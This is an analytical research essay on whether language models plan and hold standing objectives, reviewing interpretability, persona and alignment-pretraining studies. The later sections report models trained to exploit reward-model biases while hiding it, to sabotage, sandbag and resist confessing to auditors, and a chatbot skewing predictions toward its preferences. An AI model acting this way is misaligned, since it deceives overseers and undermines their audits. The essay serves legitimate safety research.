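All the models had readable information about the rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used it. In that model, a swap at the line break in just one layer redirected the rhyme in 63% of samples. Swaps at the last word of the line worked well up to about layer 30, after which their effect dropped and the effect of swaps at the line break rose. The other models used the word they had to rhyme with directly when they needed a rhyme.

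Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which attend from the line break to the last word before it. Swapping the three heads that attended to that word most had almost no effect. Swapping only the part of all five heads' outputs that came from that word changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, or 90% of the full swap's 63%. Swapping random sets of heads changed nothing. These figures are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts, and the confidence interval for the 63% runs from 48 to 78%.

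The high percentages for the last word of the line are weaker evidence of planning than they may seem. Replacing that word's activations would change the ending even if the model produced its rhyme at the last moment, because it would still have to use that word to find a rhyme. Results at the line break are more informative because the line break has no sound of its own. But the model may have stored only the sound to match there, and not yet a particular word.

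Maar and colleagues found the same exception by steering. Changing the activation at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The effect appeared in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, so instruction tuning doesn't cause these two models to store the rhyme there.

### Readable information without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen argue that reading a later token from a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model plans for it. They give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though continuing the sequence takes no planning.

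*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that activations in a Llama and a Qwen model partly predict the values the models will generate later in a random-generation task, and takes this as a sign of planning. Accuracy falls steeply for values further ahead, but rises as the context fills up, to an R² of nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen. The rise could mean that the models are forming a plan, but it could also mean that the sequence is becoming easier to predict, as a list of even numbers would.

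Hanna and Ameisen tested one earlier claim of this kind. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. Before the model wrote anything, a probe on the last token of the prompt could often predict which of four common animals it would introduce, scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 for Llama-3 8B, where 1 is perfect. Other researchers had interpreted a similar result as planning.

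Then they took two prompts that led to different animals and swapped the activations at that last token in all layers at once. If those activations contained the choice of animal, the model should have introduced the other one. Every model tested did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

The probe may have identified the animal from clues in the story's opening, which makes some animals more likely than others. The model would use the same clues later, when it reached the noun. The sentences also show little sign that the model was preparing for a particular animal. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but a cat or a squirrel can be small and curious too. The swap rules out the simple interpretation of the probe's result, that the last token holds the decision. It doesn't completely rule out an early choice, because the researchers replaced only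 one token and the model could have stored the same information at others.

Longer stretches of text raise the same problem. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, define planning as the presence of readable information about future text, and look for it at the breaks between paragraphs. They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In one method, they saved the activations at a paragraph break, copied them into an otherwise empty text, and let the model write from there. In another, they trained a linear map from the activations to a summary vector, which a separate decoder turned into text. They compared the results with the paragraph the model had actually written:

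| What the new text was based on | Similarity to the actual paragraph |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Copied activations | 0.43 |
| The paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map from the activations | 0.55 |
| The full preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations at the break therefore gave about as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens did. They conveyed the general subject quite well but the details poorly. When the researchers tried to read an outline of the whole answer from the activations at its start, they recovered little beyond the subject. In Gemma-2-9B, the activations before the break contained almost nothing about the next topic (a similarity of 0.12). The similarity was 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. Pochinkov and colleagues describe the model as relatively myopic.

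Copying activations into an empty text shows more than a probe does, because the model itself turns them into words. But the empty text gives the model no other information to use. In the original text, it can also attend to the prompt and everything it has written, and may rely on those instead of the activations, just as Qwen and Llama rely on the last word of the line rather than the line break.

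For newer and larger models, the public evidence again consists mostly of what researchers can read from activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method that translates activations into ordinary sentences. When Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet, the method produces a description in which the model plans to end on "rabbit". According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, editing such descriptions changed the model's output in specific examples, so at least some of them reflect information that the model uses. However, the descriptions can also contain false claims, and Opus 4.6, like Haiku, isn't a base model.

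### Base models and their tuned versions

The direct comparisons suggest that next-token training produces planning and that later training often strengthens it. Hanna and Ameisen ran the base versions of the Qwen-3 models on the article and verb tasks. Base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters wrote "an" correctly somewhat more often than the tuned ones. They did considerably worse on "is" and "are", and none reliably wrote "is" before "1", even though they could do the arithmetic. This is probably because the article sentences resemble ordinary text, while instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

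This comparison covers only what the models wrote. The experiments that removed and amplified features used the tuned versions, so they don't establish that the base models choose "an" through the same mechanism.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, examined the internal features of both versions of a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. They count a feature as part of a plan if it promotes a specific later token and suppressing it changes the next token, changes something in between and removes the later token from the output. A feature that affects the later token only just before the model writes it counts as improvisation. Given the line about the carrot, the tuned model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". By this standard it was improvising, because the features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word.

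The model did appear to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to write a function that sorts pairs by their second value, which has index 1 in Python. Just before the model wrote the comma that precedes the sorting rule, features for the later "1" were already active. Suppressing those features made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

Of 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned model solved, Nainani and colleagues could classify 24, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In several of its failures, it still planned, but badly. When asked for a formula containing the factor (n + 2), it had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign from a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. They conclude that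 instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it.

I would treat the 54% as suggestive at best.

The researchers chose tasks that the tuned model could solve, so the base model could only match it or do worse, and planning tasks may just be harder. Their criteria for planning may also be too generous. In the formula task, the earliest feature they count as part of the plan for "2" is active in the first layer at the word "find", near the start of the prompt, before the model has read which number to compute. The feature can hardly have been a plan for that formula, even though suppressing it affected the program.

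Maar and colleagues provide better evidence about base models, because they tested eleven of them and included interventions. Steering changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it in base models, although instruction-tuned models rhymed more reliably and usually showed stronger effects. In a separate test using questions, the researchers steered each model from one answer towards another, such as from "eye" to "heart". All 23 models then wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. Next-token training is therefore enough to produce planned targets, at least over a few words.

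### A plan or a prediction of a later word

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the model is only predicting. To give "an" the right probability, a good predictor has to estimate which noun is coming:

p(an | text) = Σ p(w | text), summed over all nouns w that take "an"

Suppose the noun will be "accountant" with probability 0.7, "bookkeeper" with 0.2 and "auditor" with 0.1. Then "an" should have probability 0.8. Removing "accountant" and rescaling the other two probabilities lowers "an" to 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. Hanna and Ameisen observed this kind of drop when they removed the features for the noun. On this description, the network predicts a later word, "accountant", and uses that prediction to predict an earlier one. Training reinforces this because it lowers the loss on "an".

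I think the description is correct for the articles, but it gives the purpose of the planned target and doesn't show that the target is absent. The experiments do rule out some weaker versions of the sceptic's view.

One possibility is that the network computes the later word but never uses it. This may well be true of the animals in the children's stories, and of the rhyme at the line break in Qwen and Llama. It can't be true of "accountant", since removing that word from the network's computation changes the article, or of "rabbit" in Haiku.

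Another possibility is that the model picks each word from the preceding text alone and then finds a way to continue. Maar and colleagues tested this with a question about seven keys, four of which are lost. Gemma3 27B normally continues the answer "Now there" with "are 3". When they steered it at the question mark towards the answer "1", it wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they typed "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so the verb alone can't explain the change in the number. The steering must have changed something about the answer before the model wrote the verb. This was an unusually clear case, and on most of the questions steering didn't change the number.

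The "green" experiment is also hard to explain by word likelihood alone. After a line ending in "grab it", hardly any poet would end the next line with "green", and nothing in the text suggests it. The model still wrote towards that word once the feature for it was injected. A sceptic can fairly reply that the injection changed the model's prediction of the ending and that the rest of the line followed from the changed prediction. But both accounts then describe the same process inside the network, in which a representation of a later word helps determine the earlier ones.

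If the text makes a planned word unlikely, a system that was only predicting the word should drop it immediately, while one that had the word as a goal might try to get back to it. Hanna and Ameisen have some relevant results, although they ran the test for another reason. They gave the Qwen models the wrong verb, such as "is" where the answer was 3. The smaller models still wrote the correct number, but they had also failed to choose the verb to match the number, so they were probably ignoring grammar rather than pursuing a plan. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, which did choose the verb correctly, tended to write "1" to fit the verb instead of the right answer.

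The evidence from articles is more mixed. After an article that didn't fit the intended noun, the best models still wrote that noun 30 to 40% of the time. An ideal predictor would have done so less often, but even these models usually wrote something else.

Haiku's features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time, which looks more like a set of candidates than one chosen word. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature for words that rhyme with "night". It is active at the end of a couplet's first line and at the line break that follows, but inactive at the line break after the second line, where the poem needs no further rhyme.

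## Whether the goals found inside a model are its own or those of the people it predicts

When a model writes a demand for the return of a deposit, the goal of getting the money back belongs to a person in the text, and the model may only be representing what that person wants. The question of whose goal it is doesn't arise for a rhyme word that the model plans.

### Inferring what the writer wants

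Andreas explains why a next-token predictor would represent such goals. People have beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be. From these they form an intention to communicate something, and they write a sentence to carry it out. The training data contain only the sentences, but a predictor that can infer the beliefs and desires behind them will predict the next sentence better. Andreas claims that these inferences also influence what language models write.

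Suppose a message about a used car comes either from a seller who wants to get rid of it or from a friend who wants to give honest advice, and that both are equally likely. The message continues, "Two other people are coming to see it this afternoon." If a seller would write this with probability 0.20 and a friend with probability 0.05, Bayes' rule gives

p(seller | sentence) = (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.8

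The car has some rust, which a friend would mention next with probability 0.6 and a seller with probability 0.1. A good predictor should assign a mention of rust a probability of 0.35 before the sentence about the other buyers and 0.20 after it. The prediction depends on what the writer wants, even though the writer never states it.

Andreas used an artificial encyclopedia to test whether a network learns to make such inferences. Its A-authors believe one set of statements, its B-authors believe another, and its O-authors believe both. Each article consists of ten statements by one unidentified author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network to predict 10,000 of these articles. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth statement then identified the type of author with 98% accuracy.

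This is close to the best possible accuracy. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an O-author will pick all five statements from the same set one time in sixteen, and so look like an A- or B-author. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore be right only about 98% of the time. The network also used the information. When Andreas set its state to the average for A-articles, it wrote like an A-author 89% of the time.

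These authors have beliefs but no goals, and Andreas cites weaker evidence on goals. When a prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", models answered 58% of a set of misleading questions truthfully, compared with about 38% for a neutral prompt and under 20% for one full of conspiracy theories. Describing the writer's aims therefore changes the output, but this experiment didn't measure what happens inside the network.

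### Subgoals that nobody labelled

More direct evidence comes from *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a study at Google by Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025). They trained sequence models on recordings of agents in two small worlds. In one, an agent on a 7 × 7 grid had to visit coloured squares in a certain order while avoiding walls. Each task had three parts, and each part was one of four fixed pairs of colours. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", visited coloured areas, and each action set the torques on its eight joints.

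The recordings contained the agents' observations and actions, but no rewards and no information about which colours the agents were heading for. The models learned only to predict the next action and observation. Kobayashi and colleagues used a six-layer transformer for the grid world and a state-space model, which works without attention, for the ant.

They then trained linear probes to read the current subgoal from the transformer's residual stream. Accuracy was about 30% in the early layers and jumped to about 50% around the middle layers, compared with 25% for guessing among the four pairs. The probes also gave the correct subgoal more probability as the agent's path revealed where it was going. An accuracy of 50% is better than it sounds, because the first steps towards one colour are often also steps towards another.

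To find out whether they could make the model pursue a chosen subgoal, they froze all its weights and trained one matrix *U* per subgoal. The matrix changes the residual stream halfway through the network:

e ← e + Ue

Here the change to an activation depends on the activation itself. For example, if *U* adds half of the second number to the first, (1, 2) becomes (2, 2) while (1, 0) stays as it is. Adding a fixed steering vector would instead change every activation by the same amount. Kobayashi and colleagues trained each matrix to make the recorded actions more probable at the steps where the agent was pursuing that matrix's subgoal, which required labeling each step with its subgoal.

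The test task in the grid world had six legs, twice as many as any training task, and none of its transitions between legs had occurred in the recordings. Switching on the right matrix for each leg got the frozen model to complete the task with a high success rate. The same method worked for the ant. Without the matrices, a model sampling its own actions had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing such a task.

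The matrices worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could read the subgoal from there through the last layer. The later layers apparently turn the subgoal into particular movements, so a change made near the end comes too late to affect those movements.

Some of this success came from the researchers, who trained the matrices after the model had finished learning, supplied the subgoal labels, and chose the order in which to switch the matrices on. The recordings they used to train the matrices also showed more efficient behaviour than those the model had learned from. But a linear change at one layer is far too simple to contain the skill of walking a robot around a wall. In the grid world, each matrix can be specified with 8,192 numbers. The ability to reach each colour was almost certainly already in the frozen network, in a form that a small change could select.

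In a further experiment without the labels, Kobayashi and colleagues added a second network, the metacontroller, which learned to generate matrices and decide when to switch between them. During training, it could see the whole recording, including what came later. Its switches coincided almost perfectly with the agents' changes of subgoal. When the researchers trained the metacontroller and the base model together instead of freezing the base model, this pattern disappeared, and the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start. This suggests that next-step prediction had produced the subgoals and the metacontroller had only found them.

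They also took the metacontroller setting for "go to blue" and activated it thirty steps into new runs, when the ant might already be heading elsewhere. The ant then reached blue in 36% of runs, compared with 23% without it. The effect is modest, but the setting came from different layouts, and the ant's training recordings contained hardly any examples of turning back.

These results come from grid worlds and a simulated robot, where a handful of subgoals account for nearly everything an agent does. They show that next-step prediction can produce representations of goals that are easy to activate from outside. Human writing has far more goals, and many of them overlap, so a language model's representations of them may be much less distinct.

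### Information about someone else, or the system's own goal

On one view, the network in these experiments only has information about somebody else's goal. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the representation as a belief about an agent's goals. Similarly, a biographer describing a general's campaigns has to know what the general wanted, but doesn't need to want it too.

On the opposing view, a goal belongs to a system for as long as it drives that system's output. When the ant walks to blue, the network moves the legs, and a state inside the network determines where they go. The agent from the recordings is no longer there, so it seems strange to say that the goal belongs to that agent.

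Andreas offers support for both views. He denies that the encyclopedia network as a whole is an agent, but says that when language models simulate goal-directed behaviour, they have goals in the same sense as a program that plans a robot's movements. Such a program pursues whatever target its user enters.

If the two sides agree about everything the network does, they disagree only about the word "own". The definition of a standing objective provides two tests that would make the dispute about more than wording. The first is whether the goal persists when the text moves to another character, for example from the tenant to the landlord. The second is whether the goal ever overrides accurate prediction.

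A goal that persists when the character changes is not necessarily the model's own, since nearly every character wants to stay alive. Bad predictions are not enough evidence either, since a model can predict badly because it lacks information. But if a goal persists across characters and also skews the predictions in its favour, it is hard to explain as information about the people in the text.

The toy models show no sign of such a goal. The encyclopedia network wrote 31% of its articles as an A-author, 33% as a B-author and 36% as an O-author, close to the equal shares in its training data. In the grid world, the subgoal that the model represented changed several times within one run. The matrices override the model's ordinary predictions, but only because researchers add them from outside.

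#### A coin that should be fair

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a test by Anthropic researchers that covers both persistence and override in a language model. The researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin toss decides which of two tasks is offered, and they cut it off just before the result. One task, calculating a probability for two dice, is among those Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, and the other, planning how to poison a city's water supply, is among those it least prefers. An accurate predictor should give heads and tails the same probability.

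When heads meant the dice, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. For a fair coin, this prediction has an expected loss about 1.6 nats higher than an even one. The missing word was also the user's, so the chatbot character's preference had affected the prediction of another character's text. The tendency appeared across 50 versions of the message, which used different tasks and swapped heads and tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model typically gave each result about 50%.

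This is good evidence that the preference came from later training. It is weaker evidence that the base model has no preferences, because the researchers chose the tasks based on the finished chatbot's preferences. If the base model favoured something else, such as text that praises AI systems, this test wouldn't detect it.

Even for the chatbot, the skew has several possible explanations. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model may have adopted the chatbot character's preferences as its own, that the character's traits may leak into everything the model writes, or that the model may have learned to predict that events will go the way the character would like. In the last case, the skew comes from a mistaken prediction about the world rather than a preference.

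Chatbots show similar biases in ordinary use. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that the values of several leading models affect their answers to factual questions, and that the models don't disclose this. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, gives the example of Claude, which estimated a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

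Lower accuracy after further training doesn't by itself indicate a goal. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that base models predict human behaviour better than their further-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. Errors are evidence of a goal only if they consistently favour some outcome, as in the coin test.

### Changing only the training text

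If the goals in a base model's output come from the agents it predicts, then changing the training text about one kind of agent should change how the model continues text about that kind of agent. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this for AI systems in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text. For another, they removed documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the text. For the other two, they added synthetic documents amounting to about 1% of the text, in which AIs facing high-stakes decisions acted against their developers' intentions (misaligned) for one model and in line with them (aligned) for the other.

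They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions with two possible actions. In one example, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
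|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the results for ordinary text and for added documents about misaligned AIs may partly reflect the lack of a clear tendency either way. The documents about aligned AIs had a much larger effect. This effect was just as strong on questions that none of the synthetic documents covered, so the model had learned more than a list of answers.

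However, the questions measure how a model expects an AI assistant to behave, so the goal they detect is a represented one. A model that has read five billion tokens about well-behaved AIs is predicting accurately when it chooses the well-behaved option. Tice and colleagues didn't test whether the same tendency appears when the text is about a human burglar, or whether the tendency ever makes the model's predictions worse. Their results fit the view that the goals belong to the predicted character, and show how much that character depends on what people write about it.

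Some of the difference remained after both models went through the same instruction tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

The effect may not persist after more intensive training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment that used some of the same documents to train a model about the size of o4-mini, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, models trained on documents about aligned AIs, documents about misaligned AIs, or no extra documents still differed in the expected order, but by less. In more realistic conversations and agentic tasks, the two kinds of documents mostly made no consistent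 difference. On some tests, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs behaved better.

#### A motive learned from descriptions

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how firmly a model holds a motive learned mainly from documents. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, and others on documents about clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. They then instruction-tuned all the models and taught them the task with 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest.

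The examples fit both goals, as with the coin at the end of every CoinRun level. When the charter and the price favoured different crews, the largest model's choice depended on the documents it had been given. It chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after documents about the charter, and the cheaper crew 92% of the time after documents about saving money.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter choices fell from 90% to 13% in the model trained on text about the charter, and price choices fell from 92% to 46% in the other model. When asked, the first model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so it had retained the information about the motive even though it mostly stopped acting on it.

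These models aren't base models, since they learned the clerk's job from examples of correct answers. The experiment suggests that a model can pick up a goal from what it reads and use it when a role calls for one. But a little evidence about the role seems to be enough to replace that goal, and a standing objective would have to be much more persistent.

### The persona account

Marks and colleagues use similar ideas to explain chatbots. In their persona selection model, a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the goals a user encounters are mainly the Assistant's, and the Assistant is made from characters in the training text.

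*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the claim that the components come first. It finds directions for character traits in OLMo-3, an open model, after 0.22% of pretraining, and these directions can still steer the finished chatbot.

The account also explains some odd results of narrow training. For example, a chatbot trained to write insecure code may go on to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues reason that a malicious character would be likely to slip flaws into someone's program, so each training example makes such characters more probable, much as the remark about other buyers made a seller more probable. The resulting character then behaves maliciously in unrelated conversations too.

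A model's statements about its own goals can mislead. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that any of Claude's later training encouraged this goal. Paperclips are a standard example in stories about AI takeover, so the model probably gave a goal that fitted an AI character.

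#### Agency outside the persona

Marks and colleagues don't know whether the Assistant accounts for all of a chatbot's goal-directed behaviour, and they describe several possibilities. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth" (a monster from horror fiction) with alien goals of its own, and it plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals.

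An intermediate possibility is that later training produces a simple mechanism that chooses which character to simulate. If developers reward a chatbot for keeping people talking, the mechanism could learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if none of its characters had that goal.

Another human-like character might also be playing the Assistant, as an actor plays a role, or the Assistant might be part of a story that leads to a particular ending. For example, if the text resembled a novel in which a helpful machine gradually becomes corrupt, the model would write towards that ending even though the Assistant didn't intend it.

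Most of these possibilities concern what later training adds. Marks and colleagues follow the usual description of base models as predictors without agency. In a footnote, they set aside the more extreme view that a base model is already an agent using its predictive abilities for its own ends. They expect later training to reuse the characters because these already provide flexible mechanisms for pursuing goals, but they also expect much more reinforcement learning to make another kind of agency more likely.

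Behaviour outside conversations gives some evidence against a shoggoth. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the words as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file. We might expect a network with strong goals of its own to show signs of them in such text. Marks and colleagues usually see none, although they count the coin test as one of the exceptions.

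Base models also lack a way to recognise their own output, which would probably be useful to a model with a goal of its own. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are when it reads its own earlier text and when it reads other models' text. In the base version of OLMo-3 32B, the spread was essentially the same for both. After supervised fine-tuning, the model became more certain when reading its own text in the Assistant's turns, and preference training extended this to text outside them. Unlike base models, further-trained models also settled on the topic of a reply to an open-ended prompt before writing its first word.

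G. and Lindsey interpret this as a shift from simulating a character towards acting as one. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that such a model recognises the Assistant, and that any "self" it has is this character. Both results suggest that next-token training alone doesn't give the model a particular point of view, though neither shows that the model has a standing objective.

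### Text written by AI assistants

Base models now learn to predict chatbots as well as people, because text from the web includes a great deal of chatbot writing and developers add more on purpose. Tice and colleagues, for instance, used AI models to write nearly 15 million documents for their experiment. Many of these chatbots were trained with reinforcement learning, so a new base model can learn to predict agents that were trained with rewards, even though it receives none itself.

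Kobayashi and colleagues made the ant recordings by training an agent with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for completing the task and for moving in the right direction. The sequence model then learned to walk to each colour just by predicting that agent's actions. The grid-world recordings came from a program that calculated shortest paths, so a model can represent subgoals without learning from reward-trained agents. But if the training data include such agents, a model can learn behaviour through prediction that originally came from rewards.

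A base model trained on recent text may output a refusal, or a statement that it wants to be helpful, because it is predicting what a chatbot would write. Marks and colleagues think that information about earlier chatbots already influences the characters of current ones. This complicates comparisons between base models and their further-trained versions, because a goal that appears in both could still have come from reinforcement learning on an older model. Tice and colleagues' filter doesn't remove this problem, since it looked for text about AI rather than text written by AI.

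A chatbot's preferences passed on in this way would still be represented goals if they affected only the text the model attributes to a chatbot. The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was presumably trained on plenty of chatbot output, and it still treated the coin as fair.

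## What evidence would show that a model has a standing objective

Most experiments on language models are weaker tests than the coin test. They test, for example, whether a probe can read a target or whether changing the target changes the output. The table lists the requirements for a convincing case that a model has a standing objective, from weakest to strongest, and how far the evidence on base models meets them.

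| Requirement | Evidence from base models |
|---|---|
| Researchers can read the target from the activations | Shown: the base version of Gemma-2-2B had features for a "2" that belonged later in its formula |
| Changing the target changes the output | Shown: steering base models towards a different sound changed their rhymes |
| Earlier steps adapt to serve the target | Shown over a few words: the same steering changed the words leading up to the rhyme |
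| The target persists across unrelated texts and characters | Not shown: the goals that researchers have found change with the author or the task |
| The target predicts behaviour in new settings better than "it predicts the text" does | Not shown: base models' answers about AI assistants fit a prediction of how such an assistant would act |
| The target wins when it conflicts with accurate prediction | Not shown: the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the coin as fair, in a test built around the finished chatbot's preferences |

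Base models therefore have planned targets, and small sequence models have subgoals that an added controller can switch on. But nobody has found a target that carries over from one text to the next.

Meeting only one of the stronger requirements wouldn't show that a model has a standing objective. A model that slightly overestimates the probability of "the" in every text has a persistent bias that makes its predictions worse, but it doesn't choose earlier words to make "the" appear later. A model that plans a rhyme chooses earlier words to fit it, but drops the rhyme when the couplet ends.

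It is particularly hard to show that an aim explains new behaviour better than prediction does. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) state that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. For example, they had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with training beyond next-token prediction, navigate text mazes, some of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. It may have acquired an aim of collecting keys, or it may have been predicting what a player would do, since keys are useful in most written games. Testing the model on a story whose hero has good reason to avoid keys would help separate these explanations.

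A behavioural test can also miss an aim that the model isn't able to pursue. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) allows for this by comparing a model's score with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

If random play scores 20 and the model scores 65 when its abilities would allow 80, the measure is (65 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.75. It requires a task in the prompt, so it shows how fully a model pursues a goal someone gives it, but not whether the model already had one.

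### Why researchers plant objectives

If researchers search a base model for a standing objective and find nothing, either the model has none or the search missed it. They can't tell which without knowing how often the search misses. To measure that, they need models in which they have planted an objective. They also need models without a planted objective, to measure how often the search gives a false positive.

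This is the purpose of an auditing game, in which one team trains a model with a known problem and other teams investigate it without knowing what the problem is. The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others at Anthropic. They trained a chatbot to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's responses during reinforcement learning.

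*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original team trained the objective into the model. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to responses that end with film recommendations or to recipes that include chocolate. Then they trained it on example responses, and finally they used reinforcement learning to make it exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so. They left some of the biases out of the later stages, so the model had seen descriptions of them but was never trained to exploit them.

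The replication used the same safeguard, holding out five biases, and its model exploited those too. The hypothesis that the model tries to please the reward model therefore predicted its new behaviour better than the hypothesis that it repeats the habits it practised. This kind of evidence is missing for base models. Even in the replication, though, the documents had described the held-out biases, so the model could have been playing a character it had read about.

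Four teams investigated the original model. Three could inspect its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose the behaviour. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective.

Prompting the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, so a hundred samples would include at least one such message about 70% of the time. Prompting it to continue a text about "the assistant" worked in 11.4% of samples. But the two methods almost never worked when Sheshadri and colleagues tried them on their replication, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against confessing. So a method that exposes an objective in one model can fail on another with nearly the same objective.

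The replication contained a sparse feature that was active both where the model exploited a bias and on the documents about biases. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded to chemistry, technology and machine learning. The researchers who found it knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't.

Human teams can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can repeat the investigation many times. A single agent found the planted objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and pooling findings from many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to the agents' successes, as they had been for the human teams. The developers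 used this game while building the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on other models.

### Success and false-alarm rates in later audits

Audits in 2026 covered more models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

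With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool, which generated many openings for the model to complete as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations did worse. On the easiest group of models, they raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained more effectively not to confess, they lowered its success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points compared with conversation alone.

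An investigator can make nine wrong guesses in AuditBench without penalty, so these figures don't include a false-alarm rate. But false alarms were a problem when the investigator could steer a model towards honesty. The model often reported faults it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. Without a false-alarm rate, we can't say how likely a positive finding is to be correct. If one model in ten had a standing objective, and a method caught 58% of those but also flagged 20% of the others, only about a quarter of the flagged models would have one.

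A smaller blind audit measured both kinds of error. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and gave an auditor these and two benign versions. In two hours, the auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. The automated part of the audit found only one saboteur by itself. Individual transcripts contained evidence against the other two, but the system lost it when summarising about 2,100 transcripts. The auditor found it by reading the most suspicious ones.

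Five models are too few to estimate either rate well. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs will still catch three out of three about 5% of the time, and a method that flags 78% of benign models will clear two out of two about as often. These saboteurs also weren't trained to conceal what they were doing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studied models that deliberately underperform, acknowledges the same problem of small samples. The study had ten models and one team of investigators, who couldn't repeat a blind test, so it couldn't estimate detection rates.

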